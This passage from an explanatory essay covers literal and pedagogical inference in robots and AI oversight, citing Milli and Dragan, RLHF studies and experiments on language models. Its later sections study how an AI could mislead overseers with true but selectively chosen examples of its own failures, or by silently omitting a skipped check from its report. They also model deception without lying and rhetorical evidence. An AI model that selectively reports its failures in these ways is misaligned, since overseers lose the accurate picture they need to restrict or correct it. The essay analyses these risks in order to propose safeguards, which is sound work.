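The theorem guarantees that the literal robot's worst result, here 7.25, is at least as good as the pedagogical robot's, here 7. This matters to a designer who has no idea whether people will teach. But the literal robot isn't necessarily better on average, and in this example the pedagogical robot has the higher average if more than a third of people teach. Part of the literal robot's advantage in the theorem also comes from having a more helpful partner, because it misjudges people who are teaching, while the pedagogical robot misjudges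 people who aren't.

The theorem also assumes that the person and robot share a payoff, so it doesn't cover a person who wants to mislead the robot. The robot must respond in the best possible way to the kind of person it expects, which requires an accurate model of her. The assumption about the person is weaker. She can teach badly, as long as she does no worse with the literal robot than if she had just done the task. If the roles were exchanged, people would have to respond in the best possible way, which is a much stronger assumption.

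### What happened with real people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in the grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Each robot had to infer from the demonstrations which of the eight reward functions was the true one.

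As the theorem predicts, the pedagogical robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also guessed slightly better than the pedagogical robot when both watched the teachers. That difference was not statistically significant, so the literal robot may not be better with teachers. But expecting to be taught brought no visible benefit in the situation where it should help.

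The pedagogical robot had the advantage with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so the real teachers must have behaved differently from the model. One reason is that they varied. The teaching model better described only 70.0% of the people who were supposed to teach, while the literal model better described 89.7% of those who were just doing the task.

Milli and Dragan then simulated a group in which 70% of people followed the teaching model and the rest followed the literal one. The pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

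In one model, each person switches between teaching and just doing the task from one step to the next. An even mix fitted the group best, and if everyone followed it, the pedagogical robot was still right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the mix that best fitted one of the real teachers, the robot's accuracy fell to 90%. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than teaching only half the time did.

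This variation can't be the whole explanation. In the simulations, a pedagogical robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, but with real people it didn't. The teachers must have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. They may have imagined a human learner and relied on that person to infer what their examples left out, whereas the model assumes they were teaching a literal robot.

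### Why a better forecast of behaviour can be a worse guide to goals

Giving the pedagogical robot the mixed model of people did not improve its guesses, even though that model predicted the teachers' steps far better than either the literal or the teaching model did.

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well a model predicts what someone will do, given her goal. Inferential accuracy is how well it identifies her goal, given what she did. Bayes' rule connects them. If m stands for the probabilities that a model gives, then

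m(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) = m(goal | behaviour) × m(behaviour)

The last term is the probability the model assigns to the behaviour when it isn't given the goal. A model that learns what people commonly do can estimate this term more accurately, and so make better predictions, but still become worse at telling one goal from another.

The paper proves this with a small table, which we can turn into a kitchen example. A robot watches a cook make three soups and six salads, and notes whether she first reaches for a pan, the bread or the lettuce. The table shows what she did and the probability that each of two models assigns to each action.

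| | Pan | Bread | Lettuce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she did when making soup | 2 times | 1 time | 0 times |
| What she did when making salad | 0 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Model 1, if she is making soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if she is making salad | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she is making soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, if she is making salad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches her behaviour perfectly, and it gives the nine observed actions a probability four times as high as Model 2 does. To infer her goals, the robot assumes that soup and salad are equally likely. The pan and the lettuce give her goal away under both models, so only the three times she reached for the bread matter. Model 1 then gives each meal a probability of 1/2, so the probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives soup 1/3 and salad 2/3. Since one of the three meals was soup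 and two were salad, its figure is (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result.)

Model 2 scores higher because its error happens to cancel out an error in the robot's prior, which makes soup and salad equally likely even though the cook made salad twice as often. With the correct prior, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 would score 0.128. The example proves that the better predictor can be worse at inferring goals, but it doesn't show that this is what went wrong for the pedagogical robot.

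A related problem arose in a larger project, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which house they wanted. During training, the assistant practised with a simulated person. The simulation that best predicted real people's actions imitated recordings of them, but its small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes it had built 71% of a house, compared with 95% for people. A version that combined imitation with planning predicted individual actions slightly less well but built at a pace closer to that of people, and assistants trained with simulations of this kind were generally better.

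In tests, real people needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with the resulting assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. Its designers didn't have to decide in advance whether people would teach, because they based the simulated person on recordings of what people did.

### Small mismatches and large ones

Mathematical results on cooperative communication seem more hopeful. Wang and colleagues proved that slightly different assumptions lead to only slightly different solutions. They also show that much depends on how far the teacher and learner carry their reasoning.

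In simulations with 100 examples and 100 hypotheses, researchers changed 3% of the entries in one party's table of which examples fit which hypotheses. As the changes grew, communication worsened more when the parties stopped after one round of reasoning than when they solved the equations fully. Most robot models stop after a round or so, including those Milli and Dragan tested, so some of the pedagogical robot's fragility might come from stopping early.

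If one party discovers a mismatch, it can also calculate an approximate correction without starting again. In the simulations, the correction worked very well when the parties disagreed about which examples fit which hypotheses, but it helped only modestly when they disagreed about how likely each example was to be used in the first place.

Both results can be true, because someone who isn't teaching at all is a large mismatch with what the robot assumes. If grass is allowed, a teacher always crosses it, while a person who is just walking crosses it half the time. When the robot sees the walker on the pavement, it is already certain that grass is forbidden, so further rounds of reasoning wouldn't help. They could even make matters worse with real people, who mostly seem to stop after about one round.

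### Why people may be unable to correct a literal robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan more directly. They argue that a pedagogical robot responds more readily to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong. They also show that a literal robot can fail to be corrigible (that is, correctable by people) in a very simple task.

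A person and a robot are building a shape from blocks and have already stacked two. She adds the third block and the robot adds the last. One possible shape needs both of the last two blocks at the side, while the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. If she wants the L and isn't teaching, she is equally likely to put her block at the side or on top. If she wants the other shape, she has to put it at the side.

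Suppose the robot initially gives the other shape a probability of only 20%. When she puts a block at the side, a literal robot doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 33%. It still rates the L as more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she had put her own block on top, she would have ruled out the shape she wanted, so they end up with an L either way.

If the literal robot initially gives the other shape a probability of b, seeing a block at the side can't raise that probability above 2b / (1 + b), however rational it thinks she is. This limit is below 50% whenever b is below one third. A pedagogical robot has no such limit. It reasons that someone who wanted the L would have put her block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean the other shape.

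This doesn't contradict the theorem. If nobody is teaching and 80% of people want an L, the literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time and the pedagogical robot only 60%, because it misreads half of the people who want an L. If everyone teaches, the pedagogical robot is always right and the literal robot is still right 80% of the time. But the 20% who want the other shape can never get it from the literal robot, whereas anyone can get the shape she wants from the pedagogical robot once she knows how it will interpret each block.

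But she has to know this, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test whether people work it out. Their proof also covers only tasks in which the person can signal her goal without any loss. Fisac and colleagues had already noted that more than one code may be possible, as with the equations for teacher and learner, so she and the robot may expect different ones.

A literal robot could avoid the problem in the block task by asking before it places the last block. It would have to recognize when its interpretation is unreliable and act on that, which current systems don't always do.

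### Do language models notice which kind of person they are dealing with?

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested language models on building instructions from two speakers. Both speakers sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. Pia did so only when it was the same as in the previous structure, so a model could safely assume it hadn't changed. That assumption was wrong for eight of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions.

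A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. A model that interpreted both speakers correctly would never ask Pia anything. It would ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction, because asking earns a net 5 points each time, while filling the gap as if she were Pia loses an average of 3.3.

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
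|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models adapted much. GPT-5.1 almost never asked questions, and the other two asked Pia nearly as often as Lisa. Yet in a separate test, all three were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's. The difference was largest for GPT-5.1, at 0.6 points on a four-point scale, so it could apparently tell the speakers apart but didn't use this to decide when to ask. Newer models may do better.

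People adapted more, although nobody answered their questions. The 40 participants who asked at least one question did so on an average of 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia.

Developers face a similar problem when they train AI systems on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and a program infers what they value from their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that these choices also depend on what people believe the system can do. Someone who expects the system to act perfectly after training may prefer the quicker of two routes, even though a system that makes mistakes would do better taking the slower one. A program that assumes her choice simply shows which route is better will therefore misinterpret it.

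The program's designers can also try to change how people give feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people the quantities that a program assumes they are comparing, trained them to follow the program's assumptions, or reworded the question. Each method brought people's choices significantly closer to at least one of the preference models that such programs use. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that a simple, literal robot may be easier for people to understand, and so easier to teach.

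## What goes wrong when an AI misjudges how its overseers read its examples?

An AI that shows people examples of its own failures can misjudge its readers in two ways. If it picks the examples at random but the overseer thinks it chose them carefully, she may rule out worse failures that it didn't happen to show. If it leaves something out because it expects her to infer it, but she reads the examples literally, she will miss it. When the AI can't tell how she reads, assuming that she reads literally usually gives a better worst-case outcome. It may do better still by telling her how it chose the examples and what it looked for but didn't find.

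### Three ways to choose a failure and two ways to read it

Consider again the AI agent whose failures may all be minor (A), minor or moderate (B), or minor, moderate or severe (C). The overseer finds these equally likely, and this time the agent itself shows her one failure. It could follow any of three policies:

- T0: it picks at random from the kinds of failure it makes.
- T1: it selects for a literal reader, so it more often shows the failures that would most raise her belief in the truth.
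- T2: it selects in the same way for a pedagogical reader, who expects it to follow T1.

The literal reader (L0) assumes strong sampling. The pedagogical reader (L1) does one round of reasoning, with α = 1.

| | Literal reader (L0) | Pedagogical reader (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure (T0) | She reads it correctly but learns little | She thinks the agent left out worse failures because it has none |
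| Selected for a literal reader (T1) | She learns what the agent planned, but nothing from its choice | She reads the choice correctly and learns more than the agent planned |
| Selected for a pedagogical reader (T2) | The agent counts on conclusions that she doesn't draw | She learns the most, though the agent is choosier than she thinks |

We can compare the six pairs by scoring each reader on the natural logarithm of the probability she gives to the truth, averaged over the three possibilities and the failures the agent might show. A perfect score is 0. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A reader who gives the truth 50% scores −0.69, while one who gives it 5% scores −3.0. Each percentage in brackets is the probability that would earn the same score if the reader gave it to the truth every time.

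| | Literal reader (L0) | Pedagogical reader (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure (T0) | −0.79 (45%) | −0.85 (43%) |
| Selected for a literal reader (T1) | −0.60 (55%) | −0.56 (57%) |
| Selected for a pedagogical reader (T2) | −0.53 (59%) | −0.45 (64%) |

Choosing examples well helps both readers a lot. The worst result comes from showing randomly chosen failures to someone who thinks the agent selected them, and most of the harm occurs in one case.

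| Score with a random failure | Literal reader | Pedagogical reader |
|---|---|---|
| A: all minor | −0.61 | −0.36 |
| B: minor or moderate | −0.91 | −0.92 |
| C: minor, moderate or severe | −0.87 | −1.28 |

If the agent's failures are all minor, the pedagogical reader is overconfident but happens to be right. If the agent also makes severe ones, a randomly chosen example will still be minor or moderate two times in three, and she will then underestimate the probability of C, the hypothesis that the agent makes severe failures. She gives C 27% instead of 40% after seeing a moderate failure, and 8% instead of 18% after a minor one.

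Simply averaging the probability that each reader gives to the truth would hide this problem. By that measure, the pedagogical reader does better with random failures, at 54% against 50%, because her gains with a harmless agent outweigh her losses with a dangerous one. But someone deciding whether to let the agent handle customer records should care more about the dangerous case.

### When the AI stops too soon

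The opposite mistake is to rely on conclusions that the overseer won't draw. Suppose all the agent's failures are minor or moderate, and it keeps showing her examples until it expects her to think this more than 70% likely. A pedagogical reader reaches 73% after one moderate failure, so an agent that assumes she reads this way stops there. If she reads literally, she has reached only 60%. She would need two more randomly chosen failures, neither of them severe, which would take her to 69% and then 77%.

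Here the mistake mostly wastes effort, because the overseer may go on checking for severe failures that never happen. The mistake is more dangerous when the AI leaves her to infer a warning. For example, an agent might end each job with a list of the checks it ran. One day it skips the backup check and leaves it off the list, expecting her to notice. If she reads the list literally, she won't learn that the agent skipped the check.

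### Is it safer to assume that overseers read literally?

The previous theorem was about robots that learn from people, but its argument also works for an AI that teaches them. Milli and Dragan don't prove this version. Suppose the AI and the overseer share a payoff U, and the AI always responds in the best possible way to the reader it imagines. Then:

U(T2, L1) ≥ U(T1, L1) ≥ U(T1, L0) ≥ U(T2, L0)

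- The first inequality holds because T2 is the best response to L1.
- The second holds if an overseer who expects selection does at least as well with T1 as one who reads it literally.
- The third holds because T1 is the best response to L0.

Suppose the agent with minor and moderate failures earns 10 points if the overseer ends up more than 70% sure of the truth, and loses 1 point for each failure she reads. If it plans for a literal reader, it shows three failures and earns 7 points with either kind of reader. If it plans for a pedagogical reader, it shows only one failure, and earns 9 points with a pedagogical reader but loses 1 point with a literal one.

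The AI must respond in the best possible way because it has to guess. When the overseer doesn't know whether the AI selected its examples, she has to guess instead, and the original theorem applies to her. Her scores for T0 and T1 follow the theorem's order: −0.56, −0.60, −0.79 and −0.85. Her worst case is also better if she reads the examples literally.

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) describes a simulation that comes close to testing the AI's choice. A speaker described one of five pictures by its colour, shape or both, and a listener had to pick it out. The listener was a neural network that had learned the words imperfectly.

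| Share of pictures identified | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker plans for a literal listener | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Speaker plans for a pragmatic listener | 80.5% | 81.2% |

A pragmatic listener, like a pedagogical reader, considers why the speaker chose particular words. Planning for a literal listener worked better even when the actual listener was pragmatic, which the theorem doesn't predict. Speakers who planned this way used more words, which helped a listener who didn't fully know the vocabulary. The accuracy figures don't penalize the extra words, and Naszádi and colleagues chose settings that maximized the difference between speakers.

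### Where the ranking fails

The ranking can fail if the AI tends to choose good examples but doesn't always choose the best one. In the table above, T2 scores higher than T1 with both readers, although by the theorem, T1 should do at least as well with a literal reader. This can happen because neither policy is a best response when α = 1. If the agent makes severe failures, T1 shows one 63% of the time and T2 74%, so T2 does better only because it is choosier. An agent that planned for a literal reader but always showed her the best example would score −0.37 with her, well above T2's −0.53. These scores are therefore a reason to choose examples more carefully, but not to assume that overseers are pedagogical readers.

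Most AI systems also have many overseers, who don't all read examples the same way. In the points example, planning for pedagogical readers raises the average score only if they make up more than 80% of the audience. The guarantee of 7 points holds for any mixture of the two kinds of reader, but a designer who knows the audience may reasonably give it up. Simulated machines can gain a lot when teacher and learner match. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a teacher that chose clear demonstrations and a learner that expected it to do so reached full accuracy twice as fast as a pair in which neither did.

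People may be less willing to read an AI this way than to read a person this way. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, showed 40 people sets of three objects, such as a red square, a red circle and a green triangle. They also saw the message "red", supposedly from ChatGPT. The sender could have said "circle" but had no word for "square", so a helpful sender probably meant the red square. People divided 100 points between the objects according to how likely they thought each was the one the sender meant.

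Participants who thought ChatGPT had sent the messages gave the intended object an average of 60 points, compared with 71 in an earlier study where people thought an adult had sent them. A literal reader would give it about 50. Of the 40 participants, 11 explained their answer by reasoning about the other possible message, while 20 said they were guessing. Yet participants rated ChatGPT's ability to choose good messages at 4.05 out of 5. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may think an AI can choose helpful messages without expecting it to do so. The task is also hard, and many people read even the adult's messages literally.

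The ranking fails completely if the AI and its overseer don't want the same thing, because the best response for the AI may then be the worst one for her.

### People can fill some gaps

The best evidence for relying on readers comes from an experiment with spoken warnings. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and click on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about some of the problems to come. One group had an assistant that named each problem in full and in order, such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of time. The other group's assistant took the briefing into account and might say only "battery low" if it expected people to know which drone it meant.

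With the second assistant, people caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% with the first. After an incomplete warning, their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, though they would have chosen a correct number only 29% of the time from the words alone. They also reacted about half a second sooner after an incomplete warning than after a full one.

This doesn't refute the ranking, because the first assistant wasn't choosing what a literal listener most needed to hear. It spent much of its time on problems people already knew about. The second assistant warned people about 94% of the problems the briefing had left out, and the first about 38%. Das and colleagues note that the assistants differed in what they mentioned, when and how fully, so the results can't show that incomplete warnings caused the benefit.

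Choosing the right problems to mention seems to have mattered most. The second assistant had a clear advantage only in scenes where the briefing covered few of the problems. In those scenes, it named both the drone and the problem in 17 of its 23 spoken warnings, so an assistant that always named both but skipped what people already knew might have done nearly as well.

The assistant also had an easier task than an AI that explains its failures, because the experimenters had written the briefings and so knew what people had heard. Anyone unsure which battery was low could look at the four readings, but an overseer can't so easily check whether an agent makes severe failures. People's beliefs about each scene afterwards were also no more accurate overall with the second assistant, which matters because an overseer needs to remember what she has learned.

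### Codes that people can't read

An AI could learn how its readers react instead of assuming it. Since tests with people are slow, developers might let it practise on another AI. But if both AIs learn at the same time, they may settle on a private code, such as using a giraffe to mean "dog".

Milli and colleagues measured how often a teacher network picks sensible examples. To teach a concept such as "red", a sensible teacher picks two pictures that have nothing else in common. When the student had first learned from random examples and then stayed fixed, the teacher network did this 87% of the time, compared with 36% for randomly chosen pairs. When the teacher and student learned together, the figure was 0%, although such a pair communicated well in a similar task with rectangles. Training the student on random examples first didn't help if the two then learned together, so the student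 apparently has to stay fixed.

Keeping the student network fixed makes the teacher's examples readable, but it doesn't ensure that the student learns as people do. When 80 people learned concepts like "red" from two pictures each, they classified new pictures correctly 76% of the time with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones. In a harder task, 60 people had to learn that the lengths of some lines clustered around two values. The teacher showed one line from each cluster. People got the whole pattern right only 18% of the time, compared with 8% after random examples. Many seem to have expected a single cluster and concluded that lengths between the two examples were typical. The student network had already learned to expect two clusters, so the teacher didn't need examples that ruled out a single cluster.

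### Modelling what the overseer believes

An overseer who misreads an AI's examples may also give it misleading feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. People rated it from videos and sometimes gave it a good rating when the hand was only in front of the ball. If training credits that rating to what the hand did, the robot learns to hover in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose crediting the rating to what the rater believed the hand did, which was to grasp the ball.

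In their model, a rating adds up the features that the rater believes are present:

rating = Σ (how strongly she believes a feature is present) × (how much she values it)

Given her beliefs, the program can infer her values from her ratings, though some doubt may remain. Suppose she believes in every video that the hand either grasped and lifted the ball or did neither. Her ratings then show only how much she values the two together, which is not enough if the robot could also grasp the ball without lifting it. The doubt disappears if her beliefs vary enough across the videos to separate every combination of features that could really occur.

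The same approach could take into account how an overseer reads examples. Suppose she rates an agent by starting from 10 points and subtracting 10 times the probability that it makes severe failures. If the agent shows her one moderate failure, she gives it 6.0 if she is a literal reader and 7.3 if she is a pedagogical one. The pedagogical reader has subtracted 2.7 points for a 27% chance of severe failures, but a program that mistook her for a literal reader would assume the chance was 40%. It would infer that she deducts only about 7 points when severe failures are certain, and train the agent to put too little weight on avoiding them.

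Nobody can write down everything an overseer believes, but Lang and Forré also prove that a less exact model of her beliefs can be enough. It must be able to represent every set of values and ratings that fits her true beliefs, and it must still leave no doubt about her values. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical, and they have not tested whether such a model would capture people's real mistakes.

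### Telling overseers how the AI chose

Changing how people read an AI's examples may be easier than modeling how they read them. The AI could say how it chose an example, such as "I picked this failure at random" or "this is the worst failure I know of". In the widget experiment, a similar statement changed how widely people generalized, but other studies found weaker effects or none.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), which tested 316 people on explanations of an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One kind of explanation listed how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. People often thought it also showed what would happen if a factor changed, which it didn't. For example, someone might see that a factor had lowered the score and conclude that the applicant should increase that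 factor.

Some participants saw only the explanation and a short note on what it meant. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation didn't provide the answer. For a third group, the chatbot also gave another explanation that did. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot, and could reply that the explanation didn't provide the answer.

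| Questions about the list of factors | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Chatbot also provides the missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly recognized as unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Answerable and answered correctly | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The second row shows that people given the warning also got more of the answerable questions right, so they had learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than simply answering "it doesn't say" more often. A second kind of explanation produced a similar pattern. But people with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of the benefit may come from the extra practice.

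Giving people more information may not be enough if its limits aren't stated. In earlier interviews, Xuan and colleagues showed nine people several explanations side by side. Some held on to their first misreading and took any agreement between the explanations as proof that it was right.

The experiment didn't test telling people how an AI selected its examples, which is different from telling them what the examples can show. Even the best group got about a third of the unanswerable questions wrong. In the failure example, telling a pedagogical reader that a failure was random would improve her average score only from −0.85 to −0.79. But if the agent makes severe failures, her score would improve from −1.28 to −0.87, so the statement helps most when a mistake is most dangerous.

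### Adding a random sample

An AI could show its overseer its worst known failure and a random sample of its work. She could learn from the failure how badly its work can go wrong, and estimate from the sample how often it does. The AI should present the two separately, because if it mixed one severe failure into 30 ordinary jobs without saying so, she might conclude that about 3% of its jobs go badly wrong.

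A random sample can't replace the chosen failure, because it easily misses rare problems. If 10% of jobs contain a severe failure, a random sample of 30 jobs has only a 4% chance of including none of them. If the rate is 1%, that chance rises to 74%. Someone other than the AI should also pick the sample, because a flawed procedure would make it less random.

### Reporting what the AI looked for and didn't find

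The most useful addition may be a report of what the AI searched for. Suppose the AI shows a moderate failure and adds that it searched its logs for severe ones and found none. Suppose also that the search had a 90% chance of finding a severe failure if the AI makes them. Without the report, a literal reader would give C a probability of 40% and a pedagogical reader would give it 27%. If they take the report into account, both should lower it to 9%.

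They agree because the agent's choice of example no longer helps to distinguish B from C. An agent that has no severe failures and an agent whose search missed its severe failures have both found only minor and moderate ones, and would choose between those in the same way. The remaining doubt depends on how likely the search was to find a severe failure if one existed.

The report therefore has to state which logs the AI searched, how it searched them and how often the same method finds failures that someone has planted there. Reporting only that nothing was found is not enough, because a search can miss whole groups of cases. Anthropic's larger scan, for example, found an incident that an earlier one had missed. The company also says it is still hard to reliably identify a model's most worrying behaviour before release.

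### Testing what overseers have learned

None of these remedies guarantees that an overseer ends up with the right beliefs, so the AI or its developers should test her on new cases. The best questions are about what the examples left out. For instance, after showing her handwritten invoices that the system misread, they could ask whether it also misreads printed ones, and let her answer that she can't tell. If she confidently says no, she is assuming that the examples cover every kind of mistake. The AI can then correct her or show her what is missing.

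A single answer is weak evidence of how someone reads. In the failure example, the two readers differ by only 13 percentage points after a moderate failure, and a person's rough estimate could easily be off by that much. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a simulated teacher that judged its learner too soon. The learner's goal was purple, but it could see only part of its surroundings and happened to move towards a yellow key while exploring. After ten actions, the teacher would have picked a demonstration for a learner that wanted yellow and could see everything. A teacher with a better model of how the learner moved was still unsure of the goal, and would have picked a demonstration that worked well across the possible goals. An AI that is unsure how its overseer reads could likewise choose examples that would lead either kind of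 reader to the truth.

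## What if the AI gains from being misunderstood?

An AI that gains from its overseer's trust can mislead her by picking true examples that make it look better than it is. These examples work best if she thinks a helpful teacher chose them. If she reads every example sceptically, she is harder to fool, but an honest AI can then teach her much less. She can avoid part of the problem by picking the examples herself.

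### Which steps fail

Suppose an agent makes minor, moderate and severe failures, and its overseer will restrict it if she finds out about the severe ones. It can only show her failures that really happened, so it shows her a minor one. As before, she initially thought there was a one in three chance that it makes severe failures.

| How she reads the minor failure | Her belief that the agent makes severe failures |
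|---|---|
| It rules out only what it contradicts (weak sampling) | 33% |
| It is a random failure (strong sampling) | 18% |
| A helpful teacher chose it (one round of reasoning) | 8% |
| A helpful teacher chose it (many rounds) | close to 0% |

The more she trusts the agent's choice, the further she ends up from the truth. The learner's equation still holds, since it is just Bayes' rule, but the teacher's equation fails because the agent no longer favours examples that raise her belief in the truth. If she knew that the agent always shows its mildest failure, she would expect to see a minor one whatever the truth was, and her belief would stay at 33%.

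The argument for planning for literal readers fails too, because the AI's best response may now be the worst one for the overseer. She now gains from expecting the AI to select its examples only if it selects them the way she expects. An honest teacher can leave the same false impression by accident, but he has every reason to correct it once he notices.

### Deceiving people without lying

People would often rather mislead someone with a true statement than lie. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, asked 96 psychology students what they would say in seven awkward situations. In one, a man has won $2,000 at poker in Las Vegas but lost $4,500 on other games, and his wife asks if he gambled. Across all seven situations, students chose the whole truth 37% of the time, something true but misleading (such as "I won $2000 playing Poker")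 37%, something uninformative 15%, and a lie 10%.

An uninformative answer reveals nothing, but it makes the listener suspicious. A misleading answer may satisfy her enough that she stops asking, but it has to contain some truth that she could use.

The researchers studied this trade-off with a game in which a pirate and an explorer see four treasure maps. Only the pirate knows which map is genuine, and he has to give the explorer a hint by revealing a few places where treasure really is buried. A misleading hint reveals places that closely match the area on one of the false maps.

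With such a hint, the pirate exploits what the explorer assumes about sampling. Suppose there are two maps, which she finds equally likely. The false one marks four squares, and the genuine one marks the same four and eight more. The pirate reveals treasure in one of the shared squares. If she assumes weak sampling, she still gives the false map a probability of 50%. If she assumes strong sampling, she gives it 75%, because the chance of picking that square at random is 1/4 on the false map and 1/12 on the genuine one. If she thinks a helpful pirate chose it (one round, α = 1), she gives the false map 90%, because he could have ruled that map out by revealing one of the other eight squares.

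In the first experiment, 120 students played the pirate. They chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more of the maps, and overall they preferred an uninformative hint. Telling them that more of the pirate's crew were deceivers made no clear difference. In the second experiment, the researchers told 76 adults directly whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. These pirates misled far more often when the explorer trusted them. Nobody played the explorer, so the experiments don't show how often the misleading hints would have succeeded.

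Ransom and colleagues model the pirate by making α negative in the teacher's equation. At α = −1, the teacher is half as likely to choose an example that would leave the learner twice as confident in the truth. If an agent with severe failures chose examples this way for a literal reader, it would show a minor failure 61% of the time, a moderate one 28% and a severe one 11%.

### When weak evidence backfires

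An overseer who knows what the AI is trying to make her believe can learn from how good its evidence is. If a prosecutor's case rests on one unconvincing witness, the jury may conclude that he has nothing better and become more confident that the defendant is innocent. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it with a further selection rule, rhetorical sampling, in which someone chooses true evidence to persuade. For a speaker who can only show true evidence, their model reduces to:

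P_speaker(d | h) ∝ P_literal(goal | d)^β

This is the teacher's equation with a different target. The speaker favours evidence that raises belief in his goal, the claim he wants accepted, whether or not h makes it true. The exponent β measures how strongly he does this. At β = 0, he picks at random from the evidence he has.

The researchers tested the idea with a game about five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge has to decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. One contestant earns a reward if she decides it is above, and he may show her one stick. Suppose all lengths were equally likely and he shows a 6-inch stick. If he picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is 5.2. If he showed his longest stick, the other four must be between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5, so the expected average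 of all five is 4. In that case, the 6-inch stick is evidence that the average is below 5 inches, even though the stick itself is longer than that.

Before judging, 723 participants said which of five sticks they expected a contestant to show. About two-thirds expected the one that best supported his case. When these people saw weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their average belief in his side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The rest averaged 50.1, so weak evidence didn't move them on average.

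This fits the theory well, but the researchers measured people's expectations rather than changing them. The people who expected weaker evidence may also have been less attentive or motivated. The model that accounted for each person's expectations fitted the judgements best, but its lead over a model without any reasoning about the contestant was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

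*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that weak evidence can count against a claim even for a perfectly rational reader, if people only publish their successes. Suppose a developer could easily have tested its agent on a thousand random jobs, but offers only three impressive transcripts as evidence that the agent is safe. An overseer has reason to wonder whether the developer ran the larger test and didn't like the result.

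### Why silence should reveal everything

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom took this reasoning further in work on what sellers disclose about their products. If buyers are sceptical enough, sellers should end up revealing almost everything.

Suppose five developers each sell an AI agent, and the agents fail severely 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times per thousand jobs. Each developer can either publish its agent's failure rate, which customers can check, or say nothing. Customers prefer a lower rate, and they know the five rates but not which agent has which.

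| Developers staying silent | Average rate among them | Who would gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

At each step, the best of the silent developers publish because customers would otherwise underestimate their agents. Customers then think less of the developers who are still silent, so more of them publish. In the end, only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers can infer its rate from its silence.

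The argument fails if enough customers don't draw this conclusion. Suppose half of them ignore silence and assume a rate of 3, while the other half reason correctly. If the developers with rates of 4 and 5 stay silent, customers' estimates average 3.75, so the developer with a rate of 4 does better by staying silent.

In laboratory games, people do behave roughly like this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who expected to get away with withholding information withheld more. A column on the policy site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is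 withheld.

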